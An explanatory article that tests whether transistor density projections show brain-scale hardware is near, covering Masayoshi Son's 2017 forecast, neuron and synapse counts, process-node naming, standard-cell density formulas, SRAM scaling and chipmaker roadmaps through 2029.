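# Do transistor density projections show that brain-scale hardware is a few years away?

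## What does it mean to say that brain-scale hardware is a few years away?

Brain-scale hardware is computing machinery that matches a human brain in some stated quantity, such as its number of parts or the amount of computation it can do. Many forecasts of when it will arrive start from the transistor, the electrically controlled switch used to build digital chips. Manufacturers have been shrinking transistors for more than sixty years, which lets them fit more onto each square millimetre. Forecasters extend that trend and compare the result with a figure for the brain, usually its number of neurons (the nerve cells that carry and process its signals), to predict a date.

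Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, made a well-known forecast of this kind in February 2017 at the Mobile World Congress, a telecom trade show in Barcelona. Sabin reported in *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity* that Son expected the number of transistors on a chip to pass the number of neurons in a human brain, which he put at 30 billion, by 2018. He also expected superintelligence within 30 years, in the form of a single chip with an IQ of 10,000. Fortune (2017) quoted him saying that this was why he had bought ARM, a British chip designer, for $32 billion.

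### Son's reasoning

The talk reused a calculation from 2010, when Son set out SoftBank's "Next 30-Year Vision". He said then that computers work in binary, with each transistor on or off, and that brain cells have exactly the same mechanism because their synapses (the connections through which neurons influence one another) are also on or off. He put the number of cells in the human cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, at about 30 billion, and said Moore's law would put more than 30 billion transistors on a chip in 2018. He added that he had done the same calculation twenty years earlier and got the same answer.

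Son compares transistors with synapses, which he treats as switches, but then counts cells instead of synapses. A typical neuron has thousands of synapses.

Son was relaxed about the exact count in 2017, and his own assumptions gave him some reason to be. He told the audience that people have had the same number of neurons for thousands of years, while the number of transistors on a chip would grow a millionfold in the next 30. (The trade publication Total Telecom reported "30 times", but the 2010 text also has a million, so this is probably a mistake.) That growth means a doubling every 18 months. At that pace, replacing Son's 30 billion neurons with the more usual estimate of 86 billion delays the crossing by a little over two years, and even a thousandfold error delays it by only 15. This argument holds only while the doubling lasts, and it doesn't address whether a transistor and a neuron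 do the same job.

### Transistors and neurons

In a transistor, the voltage on one terminal, called the gate, determines whether current can pass between two others. Engineers wire a few transistors into a circuit that performs one logical operation, such as turning its output on only when both inputs are on, and wire other small groups into cells that each hold one bit of memory. A chip, or die, is a single piece of silicon with its transistors and their wiring, and a large one today has tens of billions of transistors or more. Manufacturers also join several dies in one package that software can treat as one processor, so "transistors on a chip" can mean the number on one die or in the whole package.

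Moore's law is the observation that this number doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, first stated a stronger version in 1965. He wrote that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for at least another decade. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. At that rate, the number would grow about 33,000 times over Son's 30-year horizon, a thirtieth of what Son promised.

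Moore was describing how many components a manufacturer could put on a chip at the lowest cost per component, so Moore's law is an industrial trend with no physical principle behind it. A manufacturer can raise the count per chip by making the transistors smaller or the chip bigger, but only smaller transistors raise the density.

A neuron collects signals from other neurons, mostly through its dendrites, which are branches of the cell. When their combined effect is strong enough, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a fibre to other neurons. A spike either happens or does not, so Son's comparison is partly right. But at most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. The size of this effect varies between synapses and can change as a person learns.

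A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues published this estimate in 2009, based on the brains of four men. They broke the tissue down into a soup of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in small samples, and scaled up. About 69 billion of the neurons were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and about 16 billion were in the cerebral cortex. Son's 30 billion is therefore too low for the whole brain and too high for the cerebrum.

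Researchers estimate the number of synapses in a human brain from small pieces of tissue, because nobody has counted them all. Figures of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron give a total of roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

### When chips passed 30 billion and 86 billion

For processors, Son's date was off by about a year. Xilinx, an American maker of reprogrammable chips, sent the finished design of its Versal chip to the factory at the end of 2018. Fudzilla reported that the chip had 37 billion transistors, while Tom's Hardware's *Xilinx Starts Sampling 7nm Versal FPGA* reported 50 billion. Both figures exceed 30 billion, but the chip was not yet a product, and Xilinx (2019) announced the first shipments to customers in June 2019. That August, Xilinx unveiled the VU19P, which has 35 billion transistors. It is a weaker case because it consists of four chips on a shared base, as Tom's Hardware's *Xilinx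 Introduces World's Largest FPGA With 35 Billion Transistors* noted.

In the same month, the startup Cerebras (2019) announced a processor made from a single piece of silicon the size of a dinner plate, with more than 1.2 trillion transistors. Its transistor count passed both 30 billion and 86 billion at once, without any gain in density. The chip had about 57 times as many transistors as the largest graphics processor of the day, and about 57 times the area.

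Dies of ordinary size took longer to reach 86 billion transistors. NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI processor of 2022, had 80 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, seems to have been the first ordinary die to pass 86 billion. It had 92 billion when it appeared in October 2023, according to *Three new M3 chips at October 2023 Apple Event* (Mejia, 2023).

Rubin, the data-centre processor that NVIDIA launched in 2026, has 336 billion transistors, nearly four for every neuron in a human brain. That total is for a package with two main dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print. If each die has half the transistors, it has roughly 168 billion, or about two for every neuron.

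Son said in 2010 that the timing might shift by several years, and by that standard his first prediction came true. It had arguably come true before he published it. In 2007 Toshiba released a 16-gigabyte package of flash memory, the kind used in phones and memory cards. It had about 64 billion transistors if each stored two bits, or 128 billion if each stored one. The package was a stack of several dies, but so are many other devices in this history, and it had no ability anyone would call intelligent.

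The second prediction is for 2047, so it is still open, but transistor counts are behind the growth it assumes, at least in conventionally built processors. Doubling every 18 months from 30 billion transistors in 2018 gives about 1.2 trillion in 2026, more than three times Rubin's count.

### Three meanings of "brain-scale"

If "brain-scale" means having as many transistors as a brain has neurons, brain-scale hardware has existed for years. People who say it is still a few years or a few decades away must mean something else by the term.

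An equal number of parts is the easiest meaning to check, once we decide which parts to count. Rubin has more transistors than the brain has neurons, but 300 to 3,000 times fewer than it has synapses. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026), NVIDIA's rack of 72 Rubin packages has 220 trillion transistors, which is above the low end of the range for synapses. But the 72 processors contain only about 24 trillion of those, and most of the rest are memory cells. This count treats a transistor that stores one bit as equal to one that helps perform a multiplication, and treats both as equal to a synapse.

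People who work on simulating brains mean something more demanding. They mean enough computing power and memory to run a model of a brain, which is a program that reproduces the brain's activity as it unfolds. The number of operations per second and bytes of memory required depends on how much detail the model has to keep. A program that tracks only which neurons fire needs far less than one that follows the chemistry inside every synapse. Such hardware could also go unused for a long time, because running the model also requires a map of the brain's connections and a good account of what each neuron does with its inputs.

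In discussions of artificial intelligence, the phrase more often means enough hardware for human-level ability at some range of tasks. The program need not resemble a brain. It might need less computing than a faithful brain model, since a brain also regulates breathing and keeps a body upright, or more, if engineers' methods turn out to be less efficient than the brain's. Better software can lower the hardware requirement. This meaning is also the hardest to settle by looking at hardware alone, because a program may fail on an adequate machine if the program itself is bad.

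Son inferred ability from the number of parts. The only support for this inference is his remark that he thought a machine with "a million times more binary systems" would be smarter than people. The inference does not use the brain model, which might have connected the number of parts to ability.

### The premises of the argument

More careful forecasts allow a neuron more than one transistor. They typically observe that transistors are tiny and neurons comparatively large, and ask how many of the one would fit in the space of the other. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

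1. Within a few years, transistor density will reach some value D.
2. At density D, some number N of transistors fits in the space of one neuron.
3. N transistors can do the work of one neuron.
4. Someone can assemble enough of these groups for a whole brain, about 86 billion, connect them, power them and pay for them.

The conclusion is that brain-scale hardware is a few years away.

The first two premises together give N = D × A, where A is the chip area the forecaster allots to one neuron. The third premise is that N is at least as large as T, the number of transistors actually needed to do a neuron's work. The fourth concerns a machine with 86 billion × T transistors.

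Son in effect set T at 1. If T were 1,000, the machine would need 86 trillion transistors, about as many as 256 Rubin packages contain. If T were a million, it would need about 256,000 packages, enough to fill a very large data centre. Both values are only illustrative, but they show how much the answer depends on T, which can't be worked out from density projections.

Different versions of the claim need different premises. A claim about equal numbers of parts needs the least, only premise 1 and the small portion of premise 4 about making a single chip. It doesn't require density to rise, as the Cerebras chip showed. Premises 2 and 3 are needed only to draw a conclusion about intelligence from the count. Premise 3 must then hold with N equal to 1, and Son's only support for it is his statement that both devices are binary switches.

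A claim about running a brain model depends chiefly on premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 takes a different form here, because an ordinary computer uses the same circuits to compute the state of one neuron after another, very fast, instead of dedicating transistors to each neuron. Memory holds the states of the rest, so the premise becomes an estimate of how many operations and bytes each neuron requires. Premise 2 matters only if the machine has to be as small as a brain, since a computer the size of a warehouse can also run the model if its parts exchange data quickly enough. Density still matters indirectly, to the extent that denser chips make the machine cheaper or reduce its power use.

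A forecast of human-level ability still needs premise 4, but it replaces premises 2 and 3 with a figure for how much computing such ability takes. The forecaster can estimate how much computing the brain does and assume that a program would need about as much, which brings premise 3 back as an estimate. Alternatively, the forecaster can look at what existing AI programs can do with their hardware, and then the argument doesn't depend on neurons. Only the most ambitious claim, that hardware as compact as a brain and able to do as much work will soon exist, needs all four premises.

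Sceptics' objections concern the same premises. One objection to premise 1 is that transistors will soon stop shrinking. If this is true, it would seriously weaken the case for a machine the size of a brain, but would matter much less for one that fills a building. Another objection is that a neuron does the work of thousands of transistors. This is a good reply to Son, but it doesn't refute a forecaster who already allows for thousands unless the sceptic can also show that the true number is larger still, or that the resulting machine would be too big to build.

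## How does a process node translate into transistors per square millimetre?

The value D in the argument's first premise is a transistor density, usually given in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Manufacturers seldom publish it. They advertise a process node, which is a generation of manufacturing technology, under a label such as "5 nm" or "2 nm". Although the label is written as a length in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), it doesn't measure any part of a transistor, so D can't be calculated from it. Electronics For You's *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology To Phones* explains this about the "2 nm" phone processor that Apple announced in September 2026.

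The densest logic on N5, the 5 nm process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, has 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), according to the chip-analysis site Angstronomics, which calculated the figure from measurements of a finished chip. At that density, an average transistor takes up as much area as a square 85 nm on a side. A forecaster who took the "5 nm" label literally and allotted each transistor a square 5 nm on a side would get 40,000 MTr/mm², which is about 290 times too high.

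One MTr/mm² is one transistor per square micrometre, so the error carries over to N, the number of transistors that fit in the space of a neuron.

### How the labels came loose

Node names once gave a real dimension, the gate length, which is roughly the distance that current travels underneath a transistor's gate. The semiconductor analyst Scotten Jones (2017), in *Intel Manufacturing Day*, plotted gate length against node name and found them equal down to the 500 nm node. For a long time, the spacing of the wires also roughly matched the node name. Samuel Moore wrote in *The Node Is Nonsense* that manufacturers shrank both features by about 30% with each generation. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each transistor then needed about half the area, and density roughly doubled.

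In the mid-1990s manufacturers began to shrink the gate faster than everything else, because a shorter gate made a faster switch. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Later, leaking current made gates hard to shorten further, and they became longer than the node name suggested. Intel's 22 nm process of 2011 had 26 nm gates. Throughout, companies multiplied each node name by 0.7 to get the next one. In 2017 Mark Bohr, who ran process development at Intel, complained in *Let's clear up the node naming mess* that some companies had advanced the name even when density had hardly risen. Intel has since renamed its own processes, and now concedes that the industry stopped matching names to transistor features many years ago but kept lowering the numbers.

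The ratios between node labels are also misleading. Going from 7 nm to 5 nm should multiply density by (7/5)², or 1.96, but TSMC's N5 is 1.52 times as dense as its N7. The mismatch is larger at Intel. Its 18A process is nominally 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm, so the labels imply 2.8 times the density of its predecessor, Intel 3. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* lists the same 50 nm spacing between gates for Intel 4, Intel 3 and 18A. Only the height of the circuits shrank, and the listed dimensions give a density increase of 1.31 times. From TSMC's N5 to its N2, the labels imply a factor of 6.25, while the highest published estimate for N2 gives 2.3.

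### Counting transistors in standard cells

A better method starts from how engineers lay out logic. They arrange standard cells in rows. Each cell is a ready-made block of transistors that performs one logic function. The cells in a row all have the same height, and their widths are multiples of the contacted gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next.

*IEDM 2022* (Jones, 2023) describes the gate pitch as covering the gate, the metal contact beside it and the insulation between them. Shortening the gate alone therefore saves little room. The cell height has to fit two complementary kinds of transistor, plus the wires that connect them and supply their power. In N5, the height is equal to six wires spaced 35 nm apart, or 210 nm.

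Bohr wanted every manufacturer to publish a density based on two common cells. One is the two-input NAND gate, which has four transistors and turns its output off only when both inputs are on. The other is the scan flip-flop, a much larger cell that stores one bit between ticks of the chip's clock and has extra circuitry for testing. He weighted them to reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in typical designs:

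density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop ÷ its area)

Angstronomics filled in the sizes. On most recent processes a NAND gate is 3 gate pitches wide, and a scan flip-flop has about 32 transistors in 19 gate pitches. With G for the gate pitch and H for the cell height, the formula becomes

density = 0.6 × 4/(3GH) + 0.4 × 32/(19GH) = (0.800 + 0.674)/(GH) ≈ 1.474/(GH)

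The cell widths are approximate because large cells vary somewhat between processes. For Intel's 10 nm process, a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 272 nm give 100.3 MTr/mm², close to Intel's own figure of 100.8.

For N5, Angstronomics took the gate pitch of 51 nm and the cell height of 210 nm from electron microscope images of Apple's A15 processor. Their product is 10,710 nm². Dividing 1.474 by this area, then multiplying by the 10¹² square nanometres in a square millimetre, gives 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre.

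TSMC's N7 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm, for which the same formula gives 107.7 MTr/mm². This is too high because N7 needs two unused "dummy" gates to isolate neighbouring cells in a row, where N5 needs only one, so every N7 cell is one gate pitch wider than the formula assumes. The NAND gate then has 4 transistors in 4 pitches and the flip-flop has 32 in 20, which lowers the constant from 1.474 to 1.24. The corrected density is 90.6 MTr/mm², the figure used in the 1.52 ratio.

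With the correction, N5's improvement of 1.52 splits into a factor of 1.28 from smaller dimensions and 1.19 from removing the dummy gate. Intel reported a similar benefit, about 20%, when it made the same change at 10 nm. A manufacturer can remove that gate only once, so extrapolating from the 1.52 assumes that engineers will keep finding other kinds of savings.

Intel had a commercial reason to promote this metric in 2017. Some observers thought the company was falling behind, but its 10 nm process was denser than the ones Samsung and TSMC sold under the same name. Jones still judged the metric technically sound, and worried mainly that rivals would not release the data. But Brian Cline of Arm told Samuel Moore that chips are too diverse for one density metric, and that Arm instead measures blocks taken from complete processor designs.

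### Rival figures for the same process

Before anyone had measured N5, most published figures for its density were wrong. TSMC had said that its logic was about 1.8 times as dense as N7's, so journalists and analysts multiplied a known N7 density by 1.8 and got 171 MTr/mm². TSMC got this ratio by laying out the same Arm processor core on both processes and comparing the areas. Designers can make such a core smaller by letting it run more slowly, so the ratio depends on which two versions they compare. The 171 figure therefore combined a density from Bohr's formula with a ratio obtained by a different method.

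The estimates for N2 disagree by more. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* gave 313 MTr/mm², a number from TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyse them. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) gave 236 MTr/mm². Both figures are meant to describe N2's densest logic cells, and neither was based on measurements of an N2 chip.

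In *IEDM 2025* (2025), Jones of TechInsights explained that the firm had measured the density of N3E, the main version of TSMC's 3 nm process, and multiplied it by the improvement TSMC announced for N2. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC put that improvement at 1.15 times for a typical mixed chip and up to 1.2 times for logic alone. Dividing the N2 estimate of 313 by those factors gives an N3E figure between 261 and 272.

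That is well above other estimates for N3E. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) calculated 215.6 MTr/mm² for cells 143 nm high with a gate pitch of 48 nm, and Angstronomics got 215 with a different method. The most likely explanation is that TechInsights counted different cells. WikiChip Fuse's dimensions imply that N3E also has cells only 117 nm high, and the formula gives 262 for these. Multiplying 262 by TSMC's factor of 1.2 gives 315, which is close to 313. The match could be a coincidence, but if the explanation is right, the high figure describes N2's shortest cells, which would also be its weakest.

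The lower figure, 236, comes from an analyst called Kurnal, who posted it on X, according to Design & Reuse's *Rapidus 2HP 2 nm Node to Match TSMC N2 on Logic Density* (2025). TrendForce listed it with a gate pitch of 45 nm and a cell height of 138 nm. Bohr's formula gives 237.3 for those dimensions. That is within half a percent of the N2 figure and exactly matches the one the Design & Reuse article gives for a competing process from the Japanese startup Rapidus. So 236 appears to come from applying the standard formula to dimensions that TSMC has not confirmed.

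Multiplying WikiChip Fuse's 215.6 by TSMC's announced gain gives a third estimate, 248 to 259. For a comparison with N5's 137.6, a figure between 236 and 259 is fairer than 313, because 313 would compare N2's shortest cells with N5's ordinary dense cells. N2 would then be 1.7 to 1.9 times as dense as N5, two full generations later. N2 was in high-volume production by July 2026, according to TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* (2026), so analysts can now measure it and should have better numbers soon.

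A similar dispute over Intel's 18A is easier to settle. TechInsights estimated 238 MTr/mm², but Jones acknowledged that it had to guess Intel's pitches at the time. Intel later gave a gate pitch of 50 nm and cell heights of 160 and 180 nm. The shorter cells give a density of 184.2 MTr/mm², the same figure TrendForce reported.

The high estimate of N2's transistor density exceeds the low one by a third, which is more than N2's density gain over its predecessor. This difference matters a great deal to a company choosing a manufacturer, but much less to the argument about brain-scale hardware, because the number of transistors needed per neuron is uncertain by several powers of ten.

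### Dense cells, fast cells and finished chips

Manufacturers offer several sets of standard cells, or libraries, for each process. Up to the 3 nm generation, current in a TSMC transistor flows through thin upright ridges of silicon called fins. More fins let a transistor carry more current and can make the circuit faster, but they also make the cell taller. N5's densest library has two fins per transistor. Its high-performance library has three, with cells 280 nm high and a gate pitch of 57 nm. The high-performance library's density is only 92.3 MTr/mm², barely above that of the densest logic on N7.

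| Process | Densest dimensions (gate pitch × cell height) | Densest logic (MTr/mm²) | High-performance logic (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 57 × 240 nm | 90.6 | 64.6 |
| TSMC N5 | 51 × 210 nm | 137.6 | 92.3 |
| TSMC N3E | 48 × 143 nm | about 215 | 124 |
| TSMC N2 | unconfirmed | 236 to 313 | no reliable figure |
| Intel 18A | 50 × 160 nm | 184.2 | 163.7 |

Published comparisons nearly always use the density of the densest cell library, but real processors combine several libraries. TechInsights' *Introducing TSMC N3E As Seen In Apple M4 SoC* reports that the M4, a laptop and tablet chip made on N3E, has dense cells in its graphics unit and faster ones in its main processor cores.

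The average density of a finished chip is its transistor count divided by its area. Bohr thought this figure meaningless for comparing processes because it depends heavily on how much memory the designers include and how fast they want the chip to run. For a forecaster, it is arguably the more relevant number because nobody can build a working machine from just NAND gates and flip-flops packed edge to edge.

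Apple's A14, the first N5 chip, has 11.8 billion transistors on 88 mm², or 134 MTr/mm². That is 97% of the measured 137.6. SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* calculated only 78%, compared with more than 90% for earlier Apple chips, because it used the mistaken theoretical density of 171. Angstronomics observed that phone processors tend to come close to the formula's value, and treated this as a coincidence. It probably happens because the memory on such chips is denser than logic, while their analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, are less dense.

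NVIDIA's H100 uses a process from the same 5 nm family but is much less dense. Angstronomics put its average density at around 92 MTr/mm², while NVIDIA's figures of 80 billion transistors on 814 mm² give 98. Multiplying the H100's area by the density of N5's densest cells would give at least 110 billion transistors, about 40% more than it has. The H100's average density is close to that of N5's high-performance library, but this doesn't prove that NVIDIA used only those cells.

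The shortfall also varies between chips, so a forecaster can't just subtract a fixed amount. If all 336 billion transistors in NVIDIA's newer Rubin are in its two main dies, at about 850 mm² each, the dies average just under 200 MTr/mm². That is much closer to the densest 3 nm logic than the H100 came to the densest 5 nm logic.

### Why on-chip memory shrinks more slowly

Much of a modern processor is SRAM, the fast memory that keeps data close to the circuits using it. An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four form a loop that holds the bit, and the other two connect the loop to the wires for reading and writing. Because the cells are identical and sit in a regular grid, designers can pack them tightly. N5's cell occupies 0.021 square micrometres (µm²), which gives 286 MTr/mm², twice the density of N5's best logic.

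SRAM has been losing this lead. From N7 to N5, its cell shrank from 0.027 to 0.021 µm², which raised its density by a factor of 1.29, while logic density rose by a factor of 1.52. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the cell in N3E was exactly the same size as the one in N5. The cell in N3B, the first version of TSMC's 3 nm process, was only 5% smaller than in N5, even though logic density rose by more than half over the same step.

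At a conference in February 2025, TSMC and Intel presented the SRAM in their newest processes, N2 and 18A respectively. LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, reported that the densest cell in each measures 0.021 µm², the size TSMC had already reached with N5. Both companies still increased the number of bits per square millimetre. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) gave 38.1 megabits per square millimetre (Mb/mm²) for each, an improvement of 12% for TSMC and as much as 23% for Intel.

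| Process | SRAM cell (µm²) | Memory block (Mb/mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 0.027 | 25.0 |
| TSMC N3B | 0.0199 | 33.6 (estimate) |
| TSMC N3E | 0.021 | 31.8 (estimate) |
| TSMC N2 | 0.021 | 38.1 |
| Intel 18A | 0.021 | 38.1 |

Bits per square millimetre can rise while the cell stays the same size because a block of memory also contains circuits that select, read and write the cells. In N7, these circuits took up about a third of the block. For N2, TSMC attached up to 512 cells to each wire that carries data in and out, up from a limit of 256 with its earlier transistors, so the same number of cells needed fewer supporting circuits. The cells now fill about 80% of the block. Shrinking the supporting circuits further could increase density by at most another quarter, because the cells would then fill the whole block.

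Some conflicting figures from before the conference probably came from assuming that this overhead is the same on every process, with cells filling 70% of a block. That assumption turned out to be wrong. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* gave N2 a cell of 0.0175 µm² and 18A a density of only 31.8 Mb/mm², and both numbers follow from the 70% assumption.

SRAM is hard to shrink partly because its six-transistor cell must keep its bit when the chip reads it but change when the chip writes a new one. Weakening the two access transistors relative to those that hold the bit helps with reading but hinders writing, so designers have to balance their strengths. With fins, they could adjust strength only in whole steps, giving some transistors two fins and others one. The newer transistors in N2 and 18A replace fins with flat ribbons of silicon, whose width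 designers can set freely. Random variation between transistors also grows as they get smaller, and a memory with hundreds of millions of cells needs nearly all of them to work. Much of the recent gain in logic came from rearranging the standard cell, as with the dummy gate in N5, and Angstronomics argued that SRAM cannot benefit from such changes.

TSMC now publishes a "chip density" that takes account of this, for a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. WikiChip Fuse's *N3E Replaces N3; Comes In Many Flavors* reported that N3E is about 1.3 times as dense as N5 by this measure, and 1.6 times as dense for logic alone. If the memory and analogue parts do not improve at all, the overall factor is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, which matches the reported figure.

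WikiChip Fuse also estimated the area of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM, on successive processes. Between N5 and N3, the logic shrinks from about 43 mm² to 31 mm², and the SRAM doesn't shrink. The site put the SRAM at 12.6 mm², which must be too low, because the memory cells alone would cover 14 mm². At the site's own density estimate of 31.8 Mb/mm², the SRAM needs about 20 mm². With that correction, the whole chip shrinks from 63 mm² to 51 mm². Its average density rises by a factor of 1.23, compared with 1.38 for the logic, and SRAM's share of the area grows from 32% to 39%.

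The more memory a design needs, the less it gains from a new process. From N5 to N2, logic became at least 1.7 times as dense, while the number of bits per square millimetre in a block of SRAM rose by only about a fifth. This matters especially for brain models, which have to store the state of a very large number of synapses.

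## How much denser will chips become in the next few years?

TSMC's published plans up to 2029 would make its densest logic about 30% denser than N2. Most of the gain comes from A14 (nominally 1.4 nm), a process the company intends to put into volume production in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists A14 as 1.23 times as dense as N2 for logic, and 1.2 times for TSMC's standard mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits. If N2's logic density is 236 to 259 MTr/mm², A14's will be roughly 290 to 320.

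A13 follows in 2029. It is A14 shrunk by 3% in each direction, which saves about 6% of the area. Multiplying 1.23 by 1.06 gives the 30% increase.

The other processes on the roadmap add little density. N2U, a last refinement of the 2 nm family due in 2028, is 2 to 3% denser than N2P, the improved version of N2. A16 is N2P with the power supply wires moved to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. TSMC says this makes a chip 7 to 10% denser. The extra design work is worthwhile mainly for large AI processors that use a lot of power, and IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) reports that NVIDIA will be the first customer. A12 will bring the same wiring to the A14 generation in 2029, but TSMC has given no density figure for it.

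A16 and A14 both branch off from the 2 nm family, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply their density gains together. Multiplying every published gain from A16 to A13 gives a factor of nearly 1.5 instead of 1.3.

| Process | Volume production | Claimed density gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC A16 | 2027 | 1.07 to 1.10 (whole chip) | N2P |
| TSMC N2U | 2028 | 1.02 to 1.03 (logic) | N2P |
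| TSMC A14 | 2028 | 1.23 (logic), 1.2 (whole chip) | N2 |
| Intel 14A | 2028 | 1.3 (whole chip) | 18A |
| TSMC A13 | 2029 | 1.06 (logic) | A14 |
| TSMC A12 | 2029 | no figure | A16 |

TSMC has kept to its dates reasonably well so far, though A16 slipped from 2026 to 2027, which the company attributed to its customers' product schedules. Design & Reuse's *TSMC outlines advanced process roadmap through 2029* gave the same order and years in December 2026.

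A14 may also end the long standstill in SRAM density. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* reported a target memory cell size of less than 0.017 µm², down from 0.021 µm² in N2. Wedelek (2026), in *TSMC rozpoczyna przygotowania do wdrożenia litografii A14*, attributed the target to TSMC. Both reports are second-hand, but a later TSMC figure supports them. According to IT之家, TSMC promised 48 Mb/mm² of SRAM for A14, 1.28 times as much as N2P, at a forum in Munich in November 2026. Cells of 0.017 µm² would give about 47 Mb/mm² if they filled 80% of a memory block, as N2's cells do.

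The SRAM figure also fits TSMC's claim for whole chips. If logic becomes 1.23 times as dense, SRAM 1.28 times, and analogue circuits don't improve, TSMC's standard mix gives 0.5 × 1.23 + 0.3 × 1.28 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. For a design that is mostly memory, A14 would increase density more than the previous two generations combined.

### Intel, Samsung and the time a new process takes

TweakTown's *Intel details 14A node* (2025) reports a claimed chip density for 14A, Intel's next process, of 1.3 times that of 18A. If logic density rises by the same factor, it would go from 18A's 184 MTr/mm² to about 240, roughly what N2 already offers. This estimate is rough because gains for whole chips and for logic can differ. For example, the dimensions of 18A imply logic 1.31 times as dense as Intel 3's, but Intel's *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced process and packaging technologies* (2025) claims only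 20 to 25% more chip density for 18A-PT, a version meant for the bottom chip in a stack, than for the Intel 3 equivalent.

TechSpot gave 2029 as the date for volume manufacturing on Intel's 14A process, but Digital Citizen's *Intel Moves 14A High Volume Production Forward to 2028* later reported that Intel had moved it to 2028. Intel has also begun work on two further processes, 10A and 7A.

Jones ranked Samsung's 2 nm process third in density, after TSMC's and Intel's. In 2025 Samsung postponed its 1.4 nm process from 2027 to 2029. Given these plans, neither Intel nor Samsung seems likely to offer denser logic than TSMC this decade.

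Any much denser process that could surprise forecasters in the next few years would have to be well advanced already. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said that developing a technology such as A14, building the factories and ramping up production now takes five to seven years. SemiWiki quotes him as allowing two to three years to build a factory and another one to two to ramp it up. A process that TSMC began developing today would therefore reach high volume between late 2031 and 2033. This makes the published roadmaps close to an upper limit on density for the next few years, although any of the processes on them could still arrive late.

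### Is Moore's law slowing?

Decades of predictions that Moore's law would end have mostly been wrong so far. In 2000 the industry's roadmap listed obstacles with "no known solutions", yet density rose about 300-fold over the next two decades. A 2021 essay defending the long-run trend plotted 50 years of leading chips and found that density had doubled every 2.5 years, with very little deviation.

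The essay also put total growth over those 50 years at more than 30 million times, which would mean a doubling every two years, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The slower rate looks right. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors on 12 mm², about 190 per square millimetre. Apple's first N5 phone chip (confusingly, also called the A14) had 134 million per square millimetre in 2020. That is a 700,000-fold increase in 49 years, or one doubling every 2.5 years.

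NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2019 that Moore's law had finished and was now delivering only a few percent a year. He had a commercial interest in saying so, since NVIDIA sells processors that get much of their speed from better design. His claim was also premature, because N5 went into production the following year with 52% more density than N7 had offered two years before, or 23% a year. But from N2 to A14 the rate is about 7% a year, close to what he described.

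The table below shows how TSMC's pace has changed. The first gain and the last two are TSMC's claims, and the others come from the densities calculated earlier. The first gain, from the 16 nm process to N7, spans two generations because TSMC had a 10 nm process in between.

| Step | Years of volume production | Gain in logic density | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 2015 to 2018 | 3 | 1.9 years |
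| N7 to N5 | 2018 to 2020 | 1.52 | 3.3 years |
| N5 to N3E | 2020 to 2023 | about 1.56 | 4.7 years |
| N3E to N2 | 2023 to 2025 | 1.2 | 7.6 years |
| N2 to A14 | 2025 to 2028 | 1.23 | 10 years |

The individual rows are rough because the dates are whole years, and a difference of a few months would change the result. This rounding matters less over a longer interval. From N7 in 2018 to A14 in 2028, density should rise 3.2 to 3.5 times, doubling every five and a half to six years.

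If density had kept doubling every 2.5 years after N5, it would reach about 1,260 MTr/mm² in 2028. A14 should have about a quarter of that. A few slow steps could be normal variation in the pace of progress, but returning to the trend line would now take a sudden fourfold jump, which no manufacturer has announced.

Moore's law was originally about the number of components, however, and that number has kept growing. NVIDIA's H100 had 80 billion transistors in 2022 and Rubin has 336 billion in 2026, a doubling in slightly under two years, which is as fast as Moore's 1975 version requires. Half of the growth came from putting a second large die in the package. Which side is right therefore depends on whether you count transistors per package or per square millimetre. The argument from transistor size to brain-scale hardware relies on the count per square millimetre.

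### A billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028

The 2021 essay also projected transistor density, using the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry-wide forecast whose contributors expected logic to keep shrinking until about 2028. The essay took this to mean a density of around 10⁹ transistors per square millimetre (1,000 MTr/mm²), about 20 times the 50 MTr/mm² it gave for NVIDIA's graphics chips at the time.

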